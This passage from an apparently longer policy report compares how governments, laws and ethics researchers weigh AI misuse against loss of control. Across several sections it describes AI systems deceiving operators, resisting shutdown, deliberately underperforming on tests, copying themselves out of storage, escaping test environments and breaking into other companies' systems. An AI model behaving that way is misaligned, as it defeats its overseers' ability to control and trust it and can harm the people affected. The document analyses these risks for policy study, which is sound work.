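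Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought the core mission had not changed. Lutnick's emphasis on competition supports Carvao's interpretation, but the institute was already interested in misuse and had published its guidance on it five months earlier.

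### Rivals, escalation and unreliable weapons

Security analysts worry about rival states as well as terrorists and criminals. Hendrycks and colleagues begin their list of threats with competition between states. A country with a large enough lead in AI might be able to locate its rivals' nuclear submarines, disable their infrastructure or stop their missiles. This would not count as misuse under the narrow definition in Google DeepMind's safety plan, because the country's armed forces would be using their own systems as they intended, but it could still be the worst outcome for a country that had fallen behind.

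Even the expectation of such a lead could cause a war, because a rival might attack while it still had the chance. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They add that AI-assisted cyberattacks may be hard to trace, making it more likely that one great power will mistakenly retaliate against another. These are mainly structural risks, since each government could believe it was acting cautiously.

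Unreliable military systems are a separate worry, which Arnold and Toner discussed in their work on AI accidents. But armed forces can end up using such systems anyway because they fear falling behind. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a military might hand over one decision after another to AI, because a force without it would lose, until humans no longer had effective control. Yet they also say that adopting AI-enabled weapons, and carefully integrating AI into command systems, is increasingly essential for military strength. They don't settle how careful a government can be when its rival is less careful.

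The same pressure could affect how governments develop the most advanced AI. Before the first atomic test, scientists considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was defeat.

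### Loss of control as a security threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats uncontrolled AI as a national security threat, alongside rival states and terrorists. Besides the gradual handover of decisions, it describes two ways people could lose control. Somebody could deliberately release a capable AI agent without safeguards, or AI systems could take over AI research and improve their successors faster than people could check them. If this made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI research at full speed would probably lead to a loss of control.

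Their main remedy, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, comes from nuclear strategy. States would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed close to dominance, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. A government could support this arrangement without deciding whether misuse or misalignment is the main risk, because it would have reason to stop the project whether its rival was going to control the resulting system or lose control of it.

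*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became well protected against cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone. The paper also suggests that deterrence might slow the most advanced work but probably could not halt AI progress permanently.

Serving officials have raised the subject too. In the speech where he described how terrorists use AI, McCallum also spoke of future autonomous systems that might evade human control. The Independent (2025) reported that British spies had begun working on the problem and that he thought it would be "reckless" to ignore it. A House of Lords Library briefing that quotes the speech describes the likelihood and impact of such a loss of control as uncertain. McCallum distinguished "today's threats" from "the next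 frontier", which puts human adversaries first in time but doesn't show which danger he considered worse.

Somani and colleagues described loss of control as increasingly plausible and found that governments had no common framework for handling it. Companies' safety frameworks lacked clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an earlier paper on the American government's readiness for AI-related security threats, listed loss of control first among its three scenarios.

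Another RAND study, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), shows why officials may find the problem awkward. It describes an exercise run four times with different participants, who played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first turn, they faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were responsible and were spreading through the world's computer networks.

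The participants' preferred responses depended heavily on whom they blamed, and a response meant for China was incompatible with one meant for terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the AI agents once they had spread so far. They wanted faster ways to analyse AI systems, backup systems for critical infrastructure and a plan made in advance. Because the organisers supplied the scenario, the exercise doesn't show how likely the participants thought it was.

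The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has tried to fit loss of control into the ordinary work of intelligence analysts. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method for early warning of threats. Analysts first list behaviours that would be worrying in theory, such as deceiving operators or resisting shutdown, and then record documented cases. The warning level runs from 0, when nobody has observed any of these behaviours, to 5, when humans have lost the means of control and harm is widespread. The level is 1 when the behaviours have been seen only in research settings.

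When the institute wrote the paper, some time after September 2025, it thought there was hard evidence of malicious use of AI but not yet of AI's potential for loss of control. It also reported that each of its seven warning signs had already appeared in experiments, research or deployed systems. These claims are consistent if the signs don't show that humans would actually lose control. The institute argued that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. It concluded from two of its own exercises that policymakers knew little about the problem. Officials who never mention misalignment may therefore be unfamiliar with it, rather than having decided that it matters less.

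These works don't show what security officials in general believe, and some of the analysts have ties to the AI safety community. Hendrycks leads a safety organisation. Donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a prominent funder of research on existential risk, helped pay for RAND's exercise, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

A survey of officials would be better evidence, but none of these studies asked a sample of officials to compare misuse with misalignment. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 American experts in a Delphi study, in which respondents answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. But the respondents were experts in AI technology and policy, and they rated legal and policy measures, so their answers cannot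 show whether security officials put misuse first.

### Misuse by the state

Critics worry that a focus on outside attackers diverts attention from what governments do with AI. After Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the AI Now Institute (2025), a policy research organisation, pointed to the renamed body's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to the use of advanced AI within defence and national security. It warned that vulnerabilities in such systems could endanger security. Critics also object more broadly that agencies looking for enemies will treat their own government as the defender, even when it uses AI to watch or intimidate its citizens.

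American policy gives the objection some support. The executive order that called for guidelines on testing AI models exempted AI used as a component of a national security system, so a surveillance agency could be using AI in ways the guidelines were never meant to address.

Some of the main security texts do discuss abuse by governments. Brundage and colleagues included surveillance and repression among the threats to political security, though they thought the danger was greatest in authoritarian states. They also observed that better AI for police might help prevent crime but would not prevent authoritarian abuse. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

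A defender of the security agencies can reply that democracies already have legal means of controlling them. Agencies need legal authority to act, courts can rule against them, and legislators can question ministers and cut budgets. Terrorists and foreign intelligence services answer to none of these bodies. On this view, guidance on misuse can reasonably focus on outsiders and leave the state's own conduct to other rules. Kyle's letter is a small example of such oversight. In it he explained the institute's new role to the chair of a parliamentary committee and promised to keep both Houses informed.

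But legal oversight depends on people. Judges and legislators have to find out about a secret programme before they can stop it, and officials then have to obey them. Oversight would be much weaker in the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, where AI systems have replaced the officials.

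## What laws, summits and official reports name as the risks

Most of the main laws, summit declarations and codes of practice since 2023 name loss of control as well as misuse, usually in the same list as weapons and cyberattacks. If policymakers worried mainly about misuse, as the claim goes, these public texts would concentrate on terrorists, criminals and hostile states. The texts differ more in what they require anyone to do about each danger than in which dangers they name.

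### American executive orders

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It created a category called the "dual-use foundation model" for large general-purpose models that do well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, economic security or public health and safety. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

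A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards. In a 2023 commentary for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Paul Scharre explained that people can easily train such safeguards away, often for a few hundred dollars. The commentary described all three examples as national security risks, so at least some security analysts saw loss of control as part of their field.

Companies developing such models had to tell the government how they trained and protected them, who held the files containing the trained model, and how the models performed in red-team tests. This duty was the same whichever danger had brought a model into the category, but the testing requirements did not cover the dangers equally. Until NIST wrote its guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation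 of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Self-replication bears on loss of control because a model that can copy itself is harder to shut down. Deception was not on the list, although it was named in the definition.

The order also singled out biological misuse. The reporting duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons, and it told officials to set up a system for screening purchases of synthetic DNA. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the order as sprawling and specific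 about only a few issues, including biosecurity.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His own Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, is much narrower. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, which will determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A model that deceived its developers but was poor at hacking might not qualify. The National Security Agency makes the decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Developers can then volunteer a covered model for government examination, and agencies have 30 days to examine it before the developer releases it to other trusted partners.

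The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from AI safety, such as building human values into systems, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattack. However, American policy still addressed control. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum requiring national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The administration had no general requirement for developers to show that their models met this standard.

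Although some of the administration's measures against cyber misuse were voluntary, it also required Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

### The summits at Bletchley Park and Paris

Two days after Biden signed his order, the British government opened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had announced a focus on risks "such as misuse, loss of control and societal harms". The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, then agreed on a joint declaration.

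The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) attributes substantial risks to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It does not rank the two. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where misuse is easy to picture, but said catastrophic harm could be deliberate or unintentional. They also called fairness, privacy, bias and several related issues "critically important".

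This wording partly addressed the concerns of alignment researchers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* gave the declaration perhaps a B+ and thought it slightly better than expected, but noted that it did not mention an AI takeover or human extinction.

The Bletchley Declaration gives misuse and loss of control equal standing but creates no enforceable obligation to address either. It only encourages developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". Governments promised to study the risks together and to develop policies that might differ from country to country.

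CSIS gives a fuller account of what the delegates discussed, under four headings:

- misuse, mainly by people and groups other than states
- unexpected capabilities in the most advanced models
- "rogue AI", which develops goals that conflict with human instructions
- the spread of AI through society, with effects such as discrimination, job losses and concentrated economic power

Delegates were fairly calm about rogue AI. They resolved to define which decisions people should not hand over to AI, but they generally thought current systems were relatively easy to control and posed no existential risk. They were also fairly confident that testing and public oversight could manage unexpected capabilities.

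The summit's account of misuse left out much of what American security officials worried about, apparently in part because of who attended. Frank points out that the delegates' discussion of cyberattacks concentrated on non-state groups, while many people working on AI and cybersecurity in Washington saw China as a major concern. He thought it would have been incongruous to invite China and then argue with it about hacking.

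The fourth heading caused the most dispute. On the first day, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in which she asked whether it was not existential for an older person to lose a healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. Most of the civil society groups that had come to London were not invited to Bletchley Park, so they met at the British Library.

*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports that policymakers shifted their focus away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit. Brookings welcomed the change because it considered generally intelligent AI remote and thought that scarce money and attention should go to more urgent harms.

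A shift away from existential risk need not be a shift from misalignment to misuse, since misuse could also pose an existential risk, as with an engineered pandemic, and a misaligned system that misreads its instructions can do harm without threatening humanity. Brookings itself supported continued research on misalignment in present-day models. Its description of the Paris summit is brief and quotes nothing from the event, so it is weak evidence about which risks the delegates put first.

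### Rules for developers in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. In 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that gives these companies one way to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a website that reproduces the text, notes that signing the code is voluntary, although the duties in the Act are not. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

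The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. CSET notes that companies must always assess all four. The chapter defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking behaviour as possible sources.

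Each identified risk goes through the same procedure, so loss of control carries the same formal duties as biological weapons. The company describes how the harm might come about, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. The company must send a report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market, and continue monitoring the model afterwards.

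In places, the drafters addressed misalignment more fully than many policy texts do. Their definition of deception includes a model deliberately doing badly on a test it recognises. Their definition of an insider threat covers disgruntled employees, industrial spies and a model that copies itself out of secure storage.

The same procedures can still protect people better against some risks than others, because companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A company might set a precise limit on help with biological weapons but only a vague one on loss of control. The chapter partly addresses this by invoking the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess.

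Discrimination is not one of the four specified risks, but companies must consider it, along with privacy, democratic processes and concentration of power, when they look for other systemic risks. It is not on the list partly because the AI Act reserves the term "systemic risk" for dangers specific to the most capable models, and even a simple program can discriminate against job applicants.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, takes a different approach. Its text appears as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in a collection of AI laws and policies maintained by CSET. In their findings, the legislators mentioned catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The law itself defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring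 more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Only the first is plainly about misuse. The second would not cover a hacker who directed a model through every stage of a cyberattack, because a human was supervising, but it would cover an agent that carried out the same attack unsupervised. It does not require misalignment, since it would also cover a criminal who left an agent to work alone. Even so, more of SB 53 concerns what AI does on its own than the popular view of policymakers would suggest.

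Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. The plan must cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight while being used inside the company, where no outside customer could be misusing it.

For some incidents, the reporting rules are stricter about loss of control than about misuse. A developer must report within 15 days if it loses control of a model, or if somebody steals or tampers with one, and even one person is injured as a result. But if an ordinary customer used a model to injure ten people, the developer would have to report it only if the harm came from a catastrophic risk, which has much higher thresholds.

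The rule about deception is weaker. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls or monitoring only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might therefore never appear in an official report, unless the damage was enormous or the agent also deceived its developer in this way.

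SB 53 also covers company negligence, as its findings treat dangerous capabilities as a risk unless developers work with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". A careless developer could make either kind of disaster more likely by failing to block a terrorist's request or to notice that a model was evading its controls.

### China's safety frameworks

China put loss of control into an official framework in September 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the drafters would not rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a governing principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

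According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance, because the aim had grown from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. His commentary appeared on the website of China's cyberspace regulator, which suggests that officials did not object to it, but it was an expert's interpretation. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing Chinese concern about both the abuse of open-source models and loss of control.

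TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, according to a notice from the state news agency Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework sorts risks into those that arise in the technology itself, in its applications and in the secondary effects of AI. A criminal's abuse of a model and a hospital's careless use of one could both count as application risks, so the headings alone don't show whether the committee puts misuse first.

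The preface describes AI making cyberattacks more automated, carrying digital dangers into the physical world, and tending to improve itself. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of AI development will exceed what humans can foresee and control. Fourteen months earlier, Brookings had seen no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician.

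The framework is guidance, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described its first version as more like a "toolbox" than a hard law. The third version contains advice for developers, operators and users, and an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued a policy on agents that sets more specific duties. The Standard's version of the Straits Times article, published under the same title, reports that the policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over decisions.

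Operational loss of control is broader than a takeover. An agent that deletes the wrong files because of a software fault is temporarily out of its operator's control, even if it has no aims of its own. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a Chinese standards report on agents that deals mainly with practical problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. The report proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for humans to intervene, which would also help against a misaligned agent.

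### Comparing the texts

The texts divide the risks in different ways, so some entries in this table are approximate.

| Text | Malicious use | Loss of control | Accident | Social harm | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | CBRN weapons and cyberattacks | Evading human control by deception | General aim that systems work as intended | Discrimination, privacy, workers' rights | Report training, security and test results |
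| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | "Intentional misuse" | "Unintended issues of control" | Unintentional harm | Bias, fairness, privacy | None; encourages openness |
| EU code of practice (2025) | CBRN attacks, cyberattacks, manipulation | One of four specified risks | CBRN accidents | Considered when looking for other risks | Assess and reduce every identified systemic risk, if they sign |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | CBRN weapons | Evading control; serious crimes without oversight | "Malfunctions", in the findings | Outside the definition of catastrophic risk | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents |
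| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Offensive cyber capabilities | Not the test for coverage | Not the test for coverage | Not the test for coverage | None; invites voluntary review |
| China's Framework 3.0 (2026) | AI-assisted cyberattacks | A governing principle | Partly under risks in the technology itself | Partly under secondary risks | Guidance |

Five of the six name loss of control, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that policymakers think only about misuse. The claim fits tests and special programmes better. Executive Order 14110 singled out biological misuse for a lower threshold and a research programme, and its successor selects models by their cyber capabilities. The EU code and SB 53 are important exceptions, because their duties for loss of control are in some respects at least as strong as those for misuse.

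This may be partly because misuse is easier to test for. A government could consider misuse and misalignment equally serious and still write a more detailed rule for the one it knows how to measure.

AGORA tags laws and policies by the risks, applications and remedies they address, so a reader could count how many documents mention each risk. The count could show how often officials raise a subject, but readers would need to separate binding duties from encouragement before using it to judge priorities. For example, the Bletchley Declaration and SB 53 would each add one to the total for loss of control, though only SB 53 obliges a company to report anything. The count would also depend on how people had applied the tags, and those for SB 53 are still awaiting a second editor's review.

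### What a negotiated text can show

An official text records what its authors could agree on and had the power to adopt, which may differ from what they believe. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wrote that the work required difficult trade-offs and had to respect challenging legal constraints. They revised the chapter over several rounds with comments from AI companies, civil society and independent experts. The final list of risks does not show which of these people wanted loss of control included, or what they gave up to get it.

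SB 53 has a similar history. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have regulated the most powerful models more heavily, and then convened experts to recommend a policy. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and as a very light-touch approach that relies on transparency. Legislators who feared loss of control may have accepted a reporting law because they could not get a stricter one, while others may have voted for it because it required so little.

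Omissions can also reflect the limits of an institution's power. California's SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. A state has little authority over federal agencies, so the exclusion does not show that Californian legislators trusted those agencies with AI.

Similar lists of risks are not always independent evidence. The EU drafters state that they took account of international approaches when choosing their four risks. If one government adopts a category from another, both governments' texts will name the same danger, even though officials in the second country have added little judgement of their own. Repetition does show that a category has become acceptable in diplomacy and law, which matters to people drafting new rules.

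### Official language after the incidents of 2026

Official language became more concrete in the summer of 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance about advanced models that escape their test environments, get round safety limits and attack real systems. These are forms of loss of control that engineers can test for. The Standard reports that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had bypassed a British test environment the month before.

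Other Chinese officials emphasised different risks. On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. The Straits Times reports that Sun Lei, a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations, urged governments that month to be cautious with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, which are structural risks. President Xi Jinping had said in July that AI should "always remain under human control".

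These statements roughly match the speakers' jobs. The regulator spoke about systems that escape their limits, the security minister about foreign technology, and the diplomat about relations between states. Treating any one official as the voice of China's policy community would therefore be misleading.

On 15 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, raised both of the main dangers. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes him on the need for safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control" and for laws and rules to prevent its "abuse and misuse". He was answering questions about warnings from American AI researchers, shortly before planned talks between Xi and Trump, and he used the occasion to argue that the United Nations should have a leading role. His remarks are good evidence of the position China wanted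 to present abroad, but weaker evidence of what its officials feared most.

Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore, told reporters that Chinese and American experts largely agreed on the risks of AI but differed on how to frame and prioritise them. The Standard contrasts an American debate about threats to human existence with a Chinese view of AI as powerful but governable. It also reports that China had not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic had suggested, and preferred duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing.

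American policy also addresses more than one risk. The Congressional Research Service cites a bill called the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act among proposals to require testing of some models before release. The bill's title suggests a concern with discrimination, while the executive order signed in June 2026 calls for voluntary reviews because of cyberattacks.

China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which Tse said would be the first of its kind in the world. It could require developers to show that they can stop an agent that exceeds its instructions, whether the cause is a fault, a hijacker or the agent's own aims.

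## Why AI ethics researchers often reject both categories

Many AI ethics researchers think that much of the worst harm from AI comes from systems that work as their owners intend. For example, an employer may rank job applicants with a program that marks down women, or a police force may send patrols wherever a program predicts crime. These cases fit neither category, because no criminal has taken control of the systems and the systems have no aims of their own.

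Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have made 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other because they patrolled the first more heavily. A program trained on these records sends 60 per cent of patrols to the first district. More officers there see more offences, so the next hundred arrests also split 60 to 40 and seem to confirm the prediction. People in the first district face a higher risk of arrest for the same behaviour, even though the program predicts arrests accurately and the police are following its advice.

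Safety researchers often blame an AI system's failure on a badly specified objective. Ethics researchers, as Roytburg and Miller describe them, blame institutions that build old inequalities into new technology and apply them on a larger scale. These researchers therefore look beyond technical fixes, and want affected people to have a say in design and regulators to have more power.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a related complaint about research on existential risk. Few of the 81 peer-reviewed papers they examined considered infrastructure, politics or the power of the largest technology companies. They would rather study how institutions use AI now, because any future AI will develop out of present conditions.

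### What "misuse" and "misalignment" leave out

The developer chose to train the program on arrest records and then sold it to the police, so calling the patrols misuse would wrongly suggest that the product was sound and only the police were at fault. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes ethics researchers as believing that developers have a great deal of control over the effects of their technology and should answer for them.

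Some harm also happens before anyone uses a system. As Britain prepared for the Bletchley Park summit, an article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, listed exploitative labour practices, misappropriated data and ecological damage among the issues that safe AI would have to address. If a company underpays the workers who label its training data, customers cannot prevent that harm by using the system carefully.

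The term "misalignment" is a problem because it doesn't specify whose aims a system should serve. The patrol program may do exactly what the police chief wants but serve residents badly. Bristow and colleagues point out that developers also have to decide whether to follow people's stated goals, their behaviour or their interests, and how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Disadvantaged people may have learned to expect little, so a system that gave them what they asked for could still treat them badly. Calling a biased decision about somebody's job or credit "misalignment" can also make an injustice sound like a technical problem.

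The article in The Conversation objected that treating alignment as a technical problem lets technologists decide which risks and values count. It argued that this decision belongs to public debate and democratic institutions. It added that talk of alignment presents AI companies as guardians against rogue AI, even though their own products may be doing harm.

An alignment researcher can reply that the technical problem has to come first, because a system that nobody can steer will serve neither the police chief nor the residents, however democratically people choose its values. This is a good answer to the claim that alignment research is useless, but the article did not make that claim. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about power, because a steerable system would benefit its owners first.

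### Criminals, companies and governments

Much of what ethics researchers study is misuse, if the term is defined broadly. The police and the employer both cause harm with a system that does what they want. The popular claim is partly right, because ethics researchers worry much more about what people do with AI than about what AI might do by itself. According to Bristow and colleagues, these researchers generally consider an uncontrollable AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future, if not impossible.

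But the police may sincerely believe they are being fair, so their conduct isn't malicious use. The underpaid data workers don't fit the broad definition either, because their employer harms them in making the system rather than in using it. And when ethics researchers talk about misuse, they often have different people in mind than security analysts do.

The two groups' concerns overlap most on criminals and other individuals who set out to hurt someone. Roytburg and Miller's list of typical ethics terms includes deepfakes, hate speech and online harassment, which also concern police and security agencies.

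Security analysts and ethics researchers differ more over AI companies. Security analysts mostly want the companies to guard their models and block dangerous requests, while ethics researchers are more likely to see the companies as a source of the harm. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the editors of a special journal issue, who argued that a few rich and powerful industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications.

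Security analysts and AI ethics researchers can mean opposite things by "misuse" when they discuss governments. Asked about the misuse of facial recognition, a security analyst might think of a foreign intelligence service identifying undercover officers, while an ethics researcher might think of the police identifying protesters. The analyst would want to keep the technology from the foreign service, perhaps with the help of the police, whose use of it the ethics researcher would want to limit. A survey could record both as worried about misuse, although they might oppose each other's policies.

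The phrase "immediate risks" is just as ambiguous. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) reports that the House of Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Ethics researchers often say the same. But the near-term security risks the Lords listed were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. The paper focuses more on poorer countries, where it argues that investment in the digital economy can deepen colonial injustices.

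### Does existential risk distract from present harm?

The argument that existential risk is a distraction is older than ChatGPT. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a version from 2016. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) thought stories about superintelligence were important but might draw attention away from pressing problems.

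The dispute grew sharper in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. More than 30,000 people signed it. Critics replied that the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and ignored harm the industry was already causing. In June, an editorial in the journal Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

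Critics have suggested several ways that talk of existential risk might act as a distraction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) collected examples from the press and blogs. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru saw such talk as a diversion by people investing heavily in AI companies. David Thorstad argued that companies use it to look responsible, and that politicians use it to draw attention away from their failure to deal with present problems.

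Bristow and colleagues add that talk of extinction makes a company's product sound powerful, which helps the company attract staff and investors. The company can also call for regulation of future systems while avoiding rules for the ones it already sells. Lazar and Nelson, in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), observed that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research even as they cut work on "trust and safety". This looks like a direct trade-off, though a company might have made the same cuts to save money.

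Swoboda and colleagues tested the argument by asking whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harm. Investment in generative AI had risen nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. Executives were prominent in debates about AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives had also been influential, usually by playing risks down. In California, Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk.

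Seven researchers concluded in a paper that the distraction argument was largely unsupported, partly because the amount of attention people give to AI's dangers is not always fixed. Someone who starts to worry about one danger may become more interested in the others. One of the seven works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, but readers can check the argument for themselves.

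The argument shows that governments have not ignored present harms, but work on those harms might still have grown faster if existential risk had received less attention. Some resources are also fixed, at least for a time. If a foundation has money for ten grants, each grant it gives to an alignment project is one it cannot give to a study of hiring software. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some such trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data could be a priority for reducing present harms but do little about existential risk.

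Bareis and colleagues' evidence on political influence is uneven. They mention that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI in a 2023 speech to the European Parliament, which shows that such warnings have reached powerful people. Their most striking example, Elon Musk's alliance with President Trump, is less convincing, because on the day he took office Trump revoked the executive order that had listed AI evading human control as a danger.

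In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi tested how headlines about AI affect public opinion. Some participants read five headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms.

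One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction, as people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and there was no such effect in the larger third experiment. Participants in that experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

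Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and the participants did not control any budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but notes that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### How the safety field acquired its influence

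Part of the ethics researchers' suspicion comes from the way the AI safety community grew. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) traces the community to the early 2000s and describes a typical path into it. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds online forums about the future of AI. The student decides to work on AI risk, joins a technology company and keeps reading safety research on the community's forums.

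Large donors sped up this growth. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, paid for organisations, research and media projects. The fund closed when the exchange went bankrupt, but the community survived, with members in companies, universities and policy organisations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers who worry about existential risk have built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, perhaps losing some of academia's strengths.

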